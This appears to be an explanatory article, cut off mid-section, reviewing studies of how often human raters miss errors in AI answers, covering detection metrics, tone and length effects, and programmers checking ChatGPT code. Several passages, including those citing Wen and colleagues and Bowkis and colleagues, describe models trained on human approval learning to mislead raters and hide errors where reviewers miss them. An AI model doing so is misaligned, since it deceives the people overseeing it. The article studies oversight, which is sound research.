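# How often people miss errors in expert-level AI answers, and whether AI help improves detection

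## How human error detection is measured

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, sometimes make mistakes when they write code, answer medical questions, draft proofs or report facts, and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Human error detection is people's ability to notice these mistakes. The people who judge the answers are called raters, and they may be crowd workers, contractors for AI companies or doctors reading draft replies to patients. Researchers measure error detection by giving raters answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong and counting how many wrong ones the raters miss.

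### Why people judge AI answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's judgements to train models. Raters read a model's answers to the same question and say which they prefer, or score each one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, so that it can score answers no person has read. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual mathematical form of this step, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Finally, the developers adjust the original model to make answers with high predicted rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the original model directly on the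 preference data. Either way, training reinforces any kind of mistake that raters regularly approve.

Human ratings are also used to compare finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type in a question, see two models' answers and pick the better one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note that human ratings remain a common measure because alternatives are lacking, although raters miss subtle errors. Their paper distinguishes three rewards: correctness, the raters' judgment, and the reward model's imitation of that judgment.

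*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States about checking AI output before using it. A survey can record whether people say they check, but that doesn't show whether they find errors. In high-risk settings, checking may also be expected, since laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight, according to *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions that adding a person to an automated decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. The value of a person's check depends on how many errors they catch, which an experiment can measure.

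### The basic experiment

Researchers collect a set of AI answers, some right and some wrong, and record a verdict on each, called the reference answer. Raters see the question and the AI's answer, but not the reference answer, and either accept the AI's answer or flag it as wrong.

Raters either accept or flag each answer. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers they accept, and the catch rate is the share of wrong answers they flag. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers they flag.

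Papers use different terms for missed errors. Wen and colleagues call the miss rate the "false positive rate", because they define a "positive" as a judgement that the answer is correct. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm" for a similar error, accepting incorrect AI advice, but counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's.

Measured error detection depends on the reference answer used to decide whether the AI was wrong. Wen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with correct answers settled by three to five people working without a time limit, and programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest two other sources of reference answers for work that is hard to judge. One is a task that an expert can check easily but a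 non-expert cannot, with the expert's verdict as the reference. The other is a finished research project whose outcome the AI could not have seen in training. Any of these references can be wrong. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and a rater who notices the fault is then recorded as having raised a false alarm.

Some studies ask raters for a score instead of a yes or no, then use a cut-off to decide whether the rater accepted the answer. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, and counted anything above 50% as approval. *EduPanel* (2026), on an AI system that assesses teaching videos, had experts score their agreement with the system's outputs, some of them deliberately wrong, and counted a score of 2 or lower as a catch. Changing the cut-off changes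 both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, even when the ratings stay the same.

### Planted and natural errors

The wrong answers in such an experiment contain either planted errors, which researchers or people working for them insert on purpose, or natural errors, which a model makes on its own.

When researchers plant errors in an answer, they know exactly where each one is, so they can check that a rater found that error and did not merely object to something else. They can also plant as many as they need. But planted errors are less realistic than natural ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), an OpenAI paper, used both kinds of error in computer code, with contractors editing ChatGPT's programs to hide subtle bugs. The paper describes its planted bugs as harder for people to catch than its natural ones, more severe on average, and unrepresentative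 of the mistakes the model makes by itself. Errors planted in a hurry could have the opposite bias, because they may be crude or break the style of the text, which would make raters look better than they are. To check for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, give another reason to doubt that planted errors represent real ones. They argue that a model trained for human approval will have its remaining errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also argue that some of these errors will not resemble human mistakes, so people who plant errors for a study may never think of them. This argument is about the general effects of training, and it may or may not apply to the planted errors in a particular study.

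Studies of naturally occurring errors often rely on errors that a person has already noticed, so they leave out those the first reader missed. The natural bugs in the OpenAI study came from tasks where an earlier rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. McAleese and colleagues note that these bugs were "already caught by a person once".

Errors missing from the labels can make the measured miss rate much too low. Suppose a model makes 30 errors and the reader who labels its answers notices 20 of them. A new rater catches 15 of those 20, for a measured miss rate of 25%. The other 10 errors are labeled as correct answers. If the new rater catches only 2 of them, the true miss rate is 13 out of 30, or 43%, and the experiment counts the 2 extra catches as false alarms.

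Researchers can use an answer key or a set of automatic tests to identify wrong answers independently, so they can count natural errors even if no reader spotted them. This works for programming problems and multiple-choice questions, but it is much harder to arrange for a medical message or a long research summary.

### A worked example

A rater judges 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The rater catches 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 right answers. The catch rate is 12/20, or 60%, so the miss rate is 40%. The false alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that agree with the reference answers, is (12 + 72)/100, or 84%.

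When most answers are correct, accuracy alone is a poor measure of error detection, because most of a rater's score comes from approving correct answers. If 80% of the answers are correct, a rater who approves every answer without reading it scores 80% but catches no errors.

Someone who plans to use the approved answers will want to know what share of them are wrong. The rater approved 80 answers, 72 right and 8 wrong, so one approved answer in ten is wrong, compared with one in five of all the answers before the check. This share depends on the quality of the AI, even if the rater behaves identically. If 50 of the 100 answers had been wrong, the same 60% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate would have left 20 wrong answers among 65 approved, or 31%.

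### Separating skill from suspicion

A rater who flags every answer misses no errors, so a low miss rate may reflect skill at telling right answers from wrong ones or only a readiness to flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone, measures the two separately. Langer and colleagues apply it to people looking for inaccurate AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to the monitoring of AI systems.

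Signal detection theory assumes that the rater sees some amount of evidence that each answer is wrong. The amount is higher on average for wrong answers, but it varies, so the bell curves for right and wrong answers overlap. The rater flags every answer whose evidence exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. A suspicious rater has a low criterion, and so catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Skill is the distance between the two curves, and a rater can catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms only if that distance increases.

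Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to compute that distance, the sensitivity index d', in standard deviations:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(50%) at 0, z(84%) at about 1 and z(16%) at about −1. For the rater in the example, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d' is about 1.5. A d' of 0 means the rater cannot tell wrong answers from right ones.

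Subtracting z(false alarm rate) from z(catch rate) removes the effect of suspicion. If the curve for right answers is centered at 0, the curve for wrong answers is centered at d', and the criterion is k, then z(catch rate) is d' − k and z(false alarm rate) is −k. The difference is d', which does not depend on k.

The measure of the criterion, c, is minus the average of the two z values. A positive c means that the rater leans towards approval, and in the example c is about 0.5. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas to study when language models choose to act.

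| Rater (100 answers, 20 wrong) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Wrong among approved | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater in the example | 60% | 10% | 84% | 8 of 80 | 1.5 |
| Equally skilled, more suspicious | 80% | 25% | 76% | 4 of 64 | 1.5 |
| More skilled | 80% | 10% | 88% | 4 of 76 | 2.1 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20 of 100 | 0 |

The suspicious rater halves the number of misses but is less accurate than the rater who approves everything. Which rater is better to employ depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which d' doesn't measure. But d' can help show whether training made people better at telling right from wrong answers or only changed how often they give a particular answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a course on spotting AI-generated images. The training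 session showed 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might simply have taught people to answer "AI" more often. Comparing d' and c before and after the course tested whether it had.

d' assumes that both curves are normal and have the same spread. Yes-or-no judgements cannot test either assumption; Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this takes graded ratings, such as confidence scores. Equal spread is doubtful for AI answers, since a batch of wrong ones may contain both obvious errors and errors that almost nobody would notice. If the spreads differ, d' depends somewhat on how suspicious people are. Small samples can also produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction counts 20 catches out of 20 as 19.5.

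Raters in RLHF often choose between two answers, so their criterion, the threshold for calling an answer wrong, does not affect the result. If one answer is right and the other wrong, and the rater does not favour either position, the share of correct choices measures skill directly. Signal detection theory predicts that a rater with a d' of 1.5 will pick the right answer about 86% of the time.

### What differs from study to study

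Miss rates can differ greatly depending on raters' expertise, the time they have and the tools they can use. "Expert" covers a wide range of experience. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues recruited university students with Python experience. McAleese and colleagues used contractors who rate answers for ChatGPT's training and who reported a median of five years of Python experience. The students had ten minutes per program, while the contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write up the problems in one answer. Bowkis and colleagues expect time pressure to grow outside the laboratory as AI systems produce more work for people to review. Both the students and the contractors could run the code, and the contractors could also consult reference manuals.

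Pay can encourage reviewers to be careful or to work fast. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where errors can cause large losses, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

The share of wrong answers also affects how raters behave. People are less likely to report what they are looking for when it is rare, so they miss more of it and raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studies this prevalence effect in people who label images of blood cells. Raters may therefore catch a larger share of errors in an experiment where half the answers are wrong than they would with an assistant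 that errs once in fifty answers. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that checking a very accurate system can cost more than checking a mediocre one.

Taking the majority verdict of several raters helps only if each is more likely than not to catch the error. Epping and colleagues give the formula for three independent raters who each have a probability p of being correct: the majority is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each rater catches 60% of errors, the majority catches about 65%, but if each catches 40%, the majority catches only about 35%. Raters who tend to miss the same errors are not independent, so the formula does not hold for them.

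Studies also differ in what they tell raters to expect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments partly by the cue participants received, such as a sign of uncertainty on a particular answer or a description of where the AI tends to fail. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes may only lower the criterion, which reduces the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate but leaves d' unchanged. A cue that points to the likely place of an error can raise d'.

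## Raters judging confident and long answers

Raters also take cues from an answer's style. Those who don't look up the facts may treat a confident tone, technical words and length as signs that an answer is right. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) suspected that a confident tone would make people miss factual errors. They knew of no earlier work on this in language model evaluation, so they ran an experiment.

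### An experiment on tone

Hosking and colleagues put hidden instructions in front of requests to a model. Some instructions told the model to be authoritative and persuasive, as though it knew the subject very well, and others told it to be cautious and unsure, as though the subject were unfamiliar. Another pair asked for either short, simple words, as for a child, or long words and technical terms. A fifth group of answers had no hidden instruction. Five models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Cohere's Command, produced 1,500 answers in all to everyday requests, such as summarising a news article, writing a product description or explaining how to do something.

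The raters were crowd workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked which of seven kinds of error each answer contained, including factual errors. A third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked.

Tone can also change how many errors a model makes. To allow for this, the authors carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error and used their own verdicts as the reference. They left out refusals, because instructing the model to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

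| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the authors found one | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column is the crowd workers' figure divided by the authors'. This is the catch rate if every answer the crowd workers marked really was wrong; any false alarm would lower it. The crowd workers therefore missed at least 91% of factual errors in assertive answers, 79% in answers with no special instruction and 43% in cautious ones. The results were similar for answers that misrepresented something in the request. Crowd workers marked this error in 2.6% of assertive answers and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the authors found it in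 19.3% and 14.6%.

The counts behind these percentages are small. If the authors spread their 300 answers evenly over the five conditions, they checked about 60 in each, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% comes to two or three answers. So the experiment doesn't show that the assertive instruction made the models less accurate. The authors also knew what they expected to find when they judged the answers, and they say their verdicts are not strictly unbiased. But there is further evidence that tone matters. Across the whole collection, the second group of raters marked errors less often in answers that seemed more assertive to the third group, whether or not a hidden instruction had set the tone.

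Crowd workers marked errors most often in cautious answers, even though these contained the fewest factual errors by the authors' count, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. It looks as though raters had a lower threshold for flagging hesitant answers than assertive ones. The figures can't confirm this, because they show how often the authors and the crowd workers each marked an error but not whether they marked the same answers.

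Lack of time may explain much of the low catch rate. The instructions asked crowd workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for all seven kinds of error, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. Combining several raters' verdicts may not have helped. This experiment closely followed the set-up of an earlier one in the same paper, in which Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict of four raters. That method discards an error that only one rater notices.

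Complexity had a weaker effect. Crowd workers marked factual errors about as often in complex answers as in simple ones, while the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex ones, so the highest possible catch rates are close, at 24% for complex answers and 20% for simple ones. Complex wording seemed to hide repetition, which the authors found in 15.2% of complex answers and the crowd workers in 3.2%. Complexity and assertiveness are hard to separate, because raters tended to find simple answers less assertive.

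### How a general impression spreads

The earlier experiment suggests why tone might affect judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 texts and another score the same texts for overall quality. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so a single quality score can hide them.

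Some pairs in that experiment included an answer to a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked factual errors in them more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of an answer as good or bad influences their judgement of each separate point. An assertive tone could also influence these judgements by improving the first impression.

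Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It is unclear whether assertiveness raises scores, since better answers may simply sound surer. If raters do reward assertiveness for its own sake, RLHF will make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence for this: Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same quality score. But the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere.

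### Length against accuracy

A wrong answer can look good because of its length as well as its tone. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied accuracy and length separately. They chose 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each in twelve ways, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two had correct facts but imitated a learner of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that didn't fit the plan.

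These errors were planted, and the major ones were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and at least five hours of Netflix. Minor errors were mostly wrong numbers or made-up names.

Raters compared two answers at a time and picked the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each of the twelve kinds of answer counts as a player, each comparison as a game, and the ratings start at 1000. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, the expected score for A is:

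E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each game, a player's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual and expected scores, so an unexpected win raises it more than an expected one. A player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a 100-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead. These expected scores follow the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Because the order of the games affects the final ratings, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the games in random order.

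One group of human raters was 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, who made 5,280 comparisons in total. They all had long records of accepted work and had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering. The other group was 20 people whom the paper calls experts, who made 200 comparisons and spent about two minutes on each. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which suggests good command of English but not special knowledge of the subjects.

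| Answer | Elo from crowd workers | Elo from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

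Crowd workers rated a long answer with several major factual errors above a short correct one, 1025 to 970. That gap gives the wrong answer an expected score of 58% against the correct one. Experts rated the short correct answer well above the long one, 1029 to 892. But they also rated a long answer with one minor error more than 100 points above a short correct one, and a long answer with about three minor errors almost level with it.

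An overall preference doesn't prove that anyone missed an error. A rater could notice the advice about coffee and still prefer the answer for its other suggestions. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the comparisons with separate questions on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, crowd workers gave short answers with several major errors a rating of 955 and short correct answers a rating of 963. That 8-point gap gives the correct answers an expected score of 51%, so the crowd workers were close to guessing even when asked directly about accuracy.

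Experts did better, and Wu and Aji describe them as proficient at identifying factual errors, though not flawless. Yet length seems to have affected even their judgement of accuracy, as they rated long answers with one minor error higher (1090) than short correct answers (1040). On helpfulness, experts favoured length more than crowd workers did, rating correct long answers 229 points above correct short ones, compared with 62 points among crowd workers. Wu and Aji's explanation is that longer answers can hold more detail, which makes them more useful.

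The expert ratings are less certain than the crowd ratings because they rest on only 200 comparisons, and some kinds of answer appeared in only about 28 of them. The crowd workers' ratings are bunched around 1000, which would happen if many of them chose at random or called a tie. Crowd workers and experts agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Part of the crowd's weak preference for accuracy may therefore come from careless work rather than a preference for long answers.

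### Reversing which answer is longer

The long answers in Wu and Aji's experiment had twice as many words as the short ones, and some of the extra words were useful. The same problem arises with longer professional documents. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told each time to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. When the lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

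The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of these comparisons, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer, without reading either, would have identified the higher-level answer more often than the lawyers did. Lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, although the two answers differed by more than 960 words in a quarter of the pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer text.

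Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again in a test of how much length mattered. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the old intermediate answer had 750, the new one had about 2,250. The excellent answer won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

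Yang and colleagues estimate the part that length played with a simple model. In the original comparisons the excellent answer's win rate is 50% plus an advantage from length, L, plus an advantage from everything else, Q. After the reversal, length works against it to the same extent:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an L of 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent answer's original 20.3-point advantage above chance. With only 12 lawyers, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

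The paper doesn't attribute all of this 66% to bias. Good legal work often considers unusual cases and details, which takes more words, so a lawyer may be right to prefer the longer answer. Asking the model for a longer text can also change more than its length, for example by adding useful analysis. The 66% therefore estimates the effect of everything that came with the extra words, including any useful content.

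Other results from the study can support either reading. In the original comparisons, a bigger difference in length did not make lawyers more likely to choose the longer answer. One might expect it to if they were rewarding the amount of useful material. The lawyers also scored answers against checklists that legal experts had written for each task. These scores separated the quality levels less well than the direct comparisons did (54.2% against 66.9%). The checklists may have left out the qualities that Claude's instructions varied, or the longer answers may have met few extra requirements and won the direct comparisons mainly by looking thorough.

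JudgmentBench gives no miss rate because its reference is the quality level Claude was told to produce, not a list of errors. It does show that experience in the subject does not remove the problem of length. A senior lawyer can tell a strong argument from a weak one, but without an outside standard, it is hard for anyone, including the researchers, to say how much of the preference for the longer of two long documents is a mistake.

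### Length without added content

One way round this difficulty is to lengthen an answer without changing anything else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. GPT-4o then shortened each lengthened answer, and raters compared the longer and shorter versions. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both, any quirks of its rewriting were likely to appear in both. The researchers used the same method to add jargon, list formatting, flattery of the user or vagueness.

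For each feature, three raters judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority vote decided the result. The raters were Prolific workers who had passed the site's test for AI tasks, except that the authors judged vagueness because those questions needed specialist knowledge. Raters had to write a short reason for each choice. They preferred the lengthened answer only 33.7% of the time and the answer with added jargon only 20.9% of the time.

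So raters in the other experiments probably preferred longer answers because the extra words seemed to add something, such as more advice or legal analysis, and not because people like extra words. Raters may still miss errors, because those who don't check the added material can't tell whether it is correct. Having to write a reason may also have made the raters in this experiment more careful than most. Their dislike of jargon contrasts with the results of Hosking and colleagues, whose raters gave complex answers slightly higher scores. The request may help explain the difference, as may seeing a plainer version of the same answer alongside the technical one.

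Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave the pairs to four reward models, the models that imitate raters in RLHF. These preferred the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time on average, nearly twice as often as people did. Good answers in the comparisons used to train a reward model often share features such as lists or technical vocabulary, and the model can learn to reward those features even where they add nothing. Training can therefore favour long answers more strongly than raters would want.

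### How an AI's analysis changes decisions

In all these experiments, raters judged the AI's answer without first giving their own. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) had participants answer first. They recruited 162 people on Prolific who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. After answering a question, participants read an analysis by one of eight AI models and could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and explained any change.

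The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 trials. But people changed a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.8% of trials, ranging from none for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small model based on Llama 3.1.

Among people who were right at first and then read an analysis with a wrong answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong answer. This is a more useful figure for over-reliance, but it is not a miss rate because it leaves out everyone whose first answer was wrong. Those people were the majority, since initial accuracy was 45.7%, and they are the least able to notice the AI's mistake. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may also have protected participants from over-reliance, but the experiment had no group who saw the analysis first.

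Cheng and colleagues use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for accurate information that leads people to worse decisions because of how a model presents it. One participant correctly judged that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because the patient reported hearing well, but changed the answer after reading the AI's analysis that the wax could be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers classified, participants deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

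These explanations show the reasons people remember, which may differ from what actually influenced them. In the experiment with people, the models' analyses also differed in content as well as style, so a change of answer could have come from a false claim or a true but misleading one rather than from the wording. A second experiment changed only the language and kept the information fixed, but its decision-makers were language models. The evidence that wording alone changes human decisions is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, and whether persuasive explanations sway practising doctors would need to be tested on doctors.

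### Trained raters with checkable answers

People can do much better than the crowd workers in these studies. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built ReaLMistake, a collection of AI answers for testing whether language models can find errors. To get reliable labels, they trained 14 faculty members and graduate students on practice cases, then had them judge 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. The work took 90 hours, or about six minutes an answer.

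Kamoi and colleagues chose the tasks so that people could agree on what counts as an error. In one task, the model wrote a maths problem that had to meet a list of requirements, and then solved it. In another, it checked whether a given passage supported each part of a claim. In the third, it received factual questions, some of which were impossible to answer because they contained a small mistake. The errors occurred naturally, but the researchers avoided matters of taste, such as whether a summary includes the most important points. They also used school-level maths and facts from Wikipedia so that the raters could understand the material.

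Human experts reportedly averaged an F1 of 95.7% on these tasks. F1 combines the catch rate, which papers on this subject often call recall, with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

This average is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a rater can't get a high F1 by flagging everything unless most answers are wrong. The rater in the worked example flagged 20 answers, 12 of them correctly, so precision, catch rate and F1 are all 60%. F1 also depends on how common errors are. If half the answers had been wrong, the same rater's F1 would have been 71%.

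This matters for ReaLMistake because most of its answers are wrong, including about 62% of GPT-4's and 80% of Llama 2's. Someone who flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 77% on GPT-4's answers and 89% on Llama 2's. The experts' score of 95.7% is still well above that. If it came from a single set of answers, they must have caught at least about 92% of the wrong ones. Kamoi and colleagues also tested 12 language models of the time as error detectors, and all of them did much worse than the experts.

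Several things may explain why the trained raters did better than the crowd workers of Hosking and colleagues, who caught at most about one in five factual errors in ordinary answers. The trained raters spent more than twice as long on each answer and only had to decide whether it met clear criteria. For one of the tasks, they had the evidence in front of them. Most of the answers they judged contained errors, whereas only about a fifth of those the crowd workers judged contained factual errors, and people tend to miss what is rare. No experiment here varied one of these conditions alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from easier material.

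Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per comparison and spotted major errors in general-knowledge answers, but length still influenced their judgments. Yang and colleagues' lawyers had far more subject knowledge but no agreed list of errors to look for. The high score on ReaLMistake therefore applies to short answers with clear criteria and several minutes per check. Kamoi and colleagues excluded tasks that need expert knowledge or very long documents because raters would have found them too difficult to label.

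## Programmers reading ChatGPT's answers to coding questions

Programming needs the kind of expert knowledge that ReaLMistake left out, but programmers can check many answers by running the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) measured how well programmers check ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow. On that website, programmers answer one another's questions, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted.

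### ChatGPT's errors

Kabir and colleagues sampled 517 questions, balanced by popularity, by whether they were posted before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by type (explanations, instructions or help with faulty code). They put each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and kept its first answer.

Two of the authors labelled the answers for correctness, sentence by sentence. They compared each answer with the accepted human answer and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They practised on the same answers until they agreed well (a kappa of 0.83) and then divided the rest, so most answers had only one judge. The labelling took 216 hours of work, or about 25 minutes an answer.

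The researchers found wrong information in 52% of the answers. Of these, 54% had a conceptual error, meaning ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. In one case a website didn't show its file upload option, and ChatGPT gave advice about file paths when the page's HTML needed a small correction. Factual errors, such as a claim that a function solves a problem when it doesn't, appeared in 36% of the wrong answers. Another 28% had errors in the code, and 12% used the wrong terms, for example by labelling Python code as Perl. Some answers had several types of error. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once. Most came from faulty logic (48%) or from misusing or inventing functions and libraries (39%).

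The 52% error rate comes from a strict standard, under which a single wrong term made an answer count as wrong. It also describes GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced. Kabir and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and it answered only 6 correctly, but GPT-4 is now old too.

### What twelve programmers missed

Kabir and colleagues then gave eight of the questions to 12 programmers: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer, with three to eight years of programming experience. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in random order and in the same format. They rated the correctness of each from 1 to 5, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could search the web, read documentation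 and run the code, but couldn't open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

The programmers overlooked 39% of the wrong answers, but this figure is imprecise. Participants rated 56 pairs of answers, and if ChatGPT was wrong in five-eighths of them, the miss rate is based on about 35 judgements. Even if these were independent, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. The paper also does not specify which scores counted as accepting an answer.

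Kabir and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate, meaning how often participants marked correct answers as wrong, so we can't separate skill at spotting errors from suspicion. Participants correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so they might have marked some of its answers down for sounding like ChatGPT.

Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which left roughly two minutes per answer, including time to fill in the survey. The researchers had needed about 25 minutes. In other ways the test was easier than ordinary use, because most of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and participants could compare them with an accepted human answer, which a programmer asking ChatGPT directly doesn't have.

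Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. So in about 27% of all comparisons, a programmer chose a wrong answer over the accepted human one. Participants may have noticed the error in some of these cases and preferred the answer anyway, but 10 of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

When the researchers asked participants why they had missed errors, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, and solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no statistically significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it. With 12 participants, only a strong link would have shown up. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-organised style, and one of them said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". ChatGPT's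 answers were about 25% longer than the human ones, which may have made them seem more thorough.

### Errors that reading doesn't reveal

Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors, or underestimated them, when checking required running code or reading long documentation. The study doesn't report separate miss rates for these errors, but its examples suggest why some are harder to catch.

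A careful reader can notice that an answer addresses a different question, or that a loop's condition requires a number to be both below 0 and above 10. Other errors show up when someone runs the code, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. One of ChatGPT's programs kept decreasing a variable until it divided by zero, an error that is easy to miss when reading the code but stops the program.

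Code can also run and give the expected result but still be wrong, because it uses a library in a way that the documentation warns against. Many security faults are like this, since an insecure program usually behaves normally until someone attacks it. All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, but only seven mentioned looking up unfamiliar concepts or reading documentation.

### Security faults in working code

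Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had 47 people write short programs in which security mattered. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could use the web and had up to two hours. Two researchers then examined each program for security mistakes.

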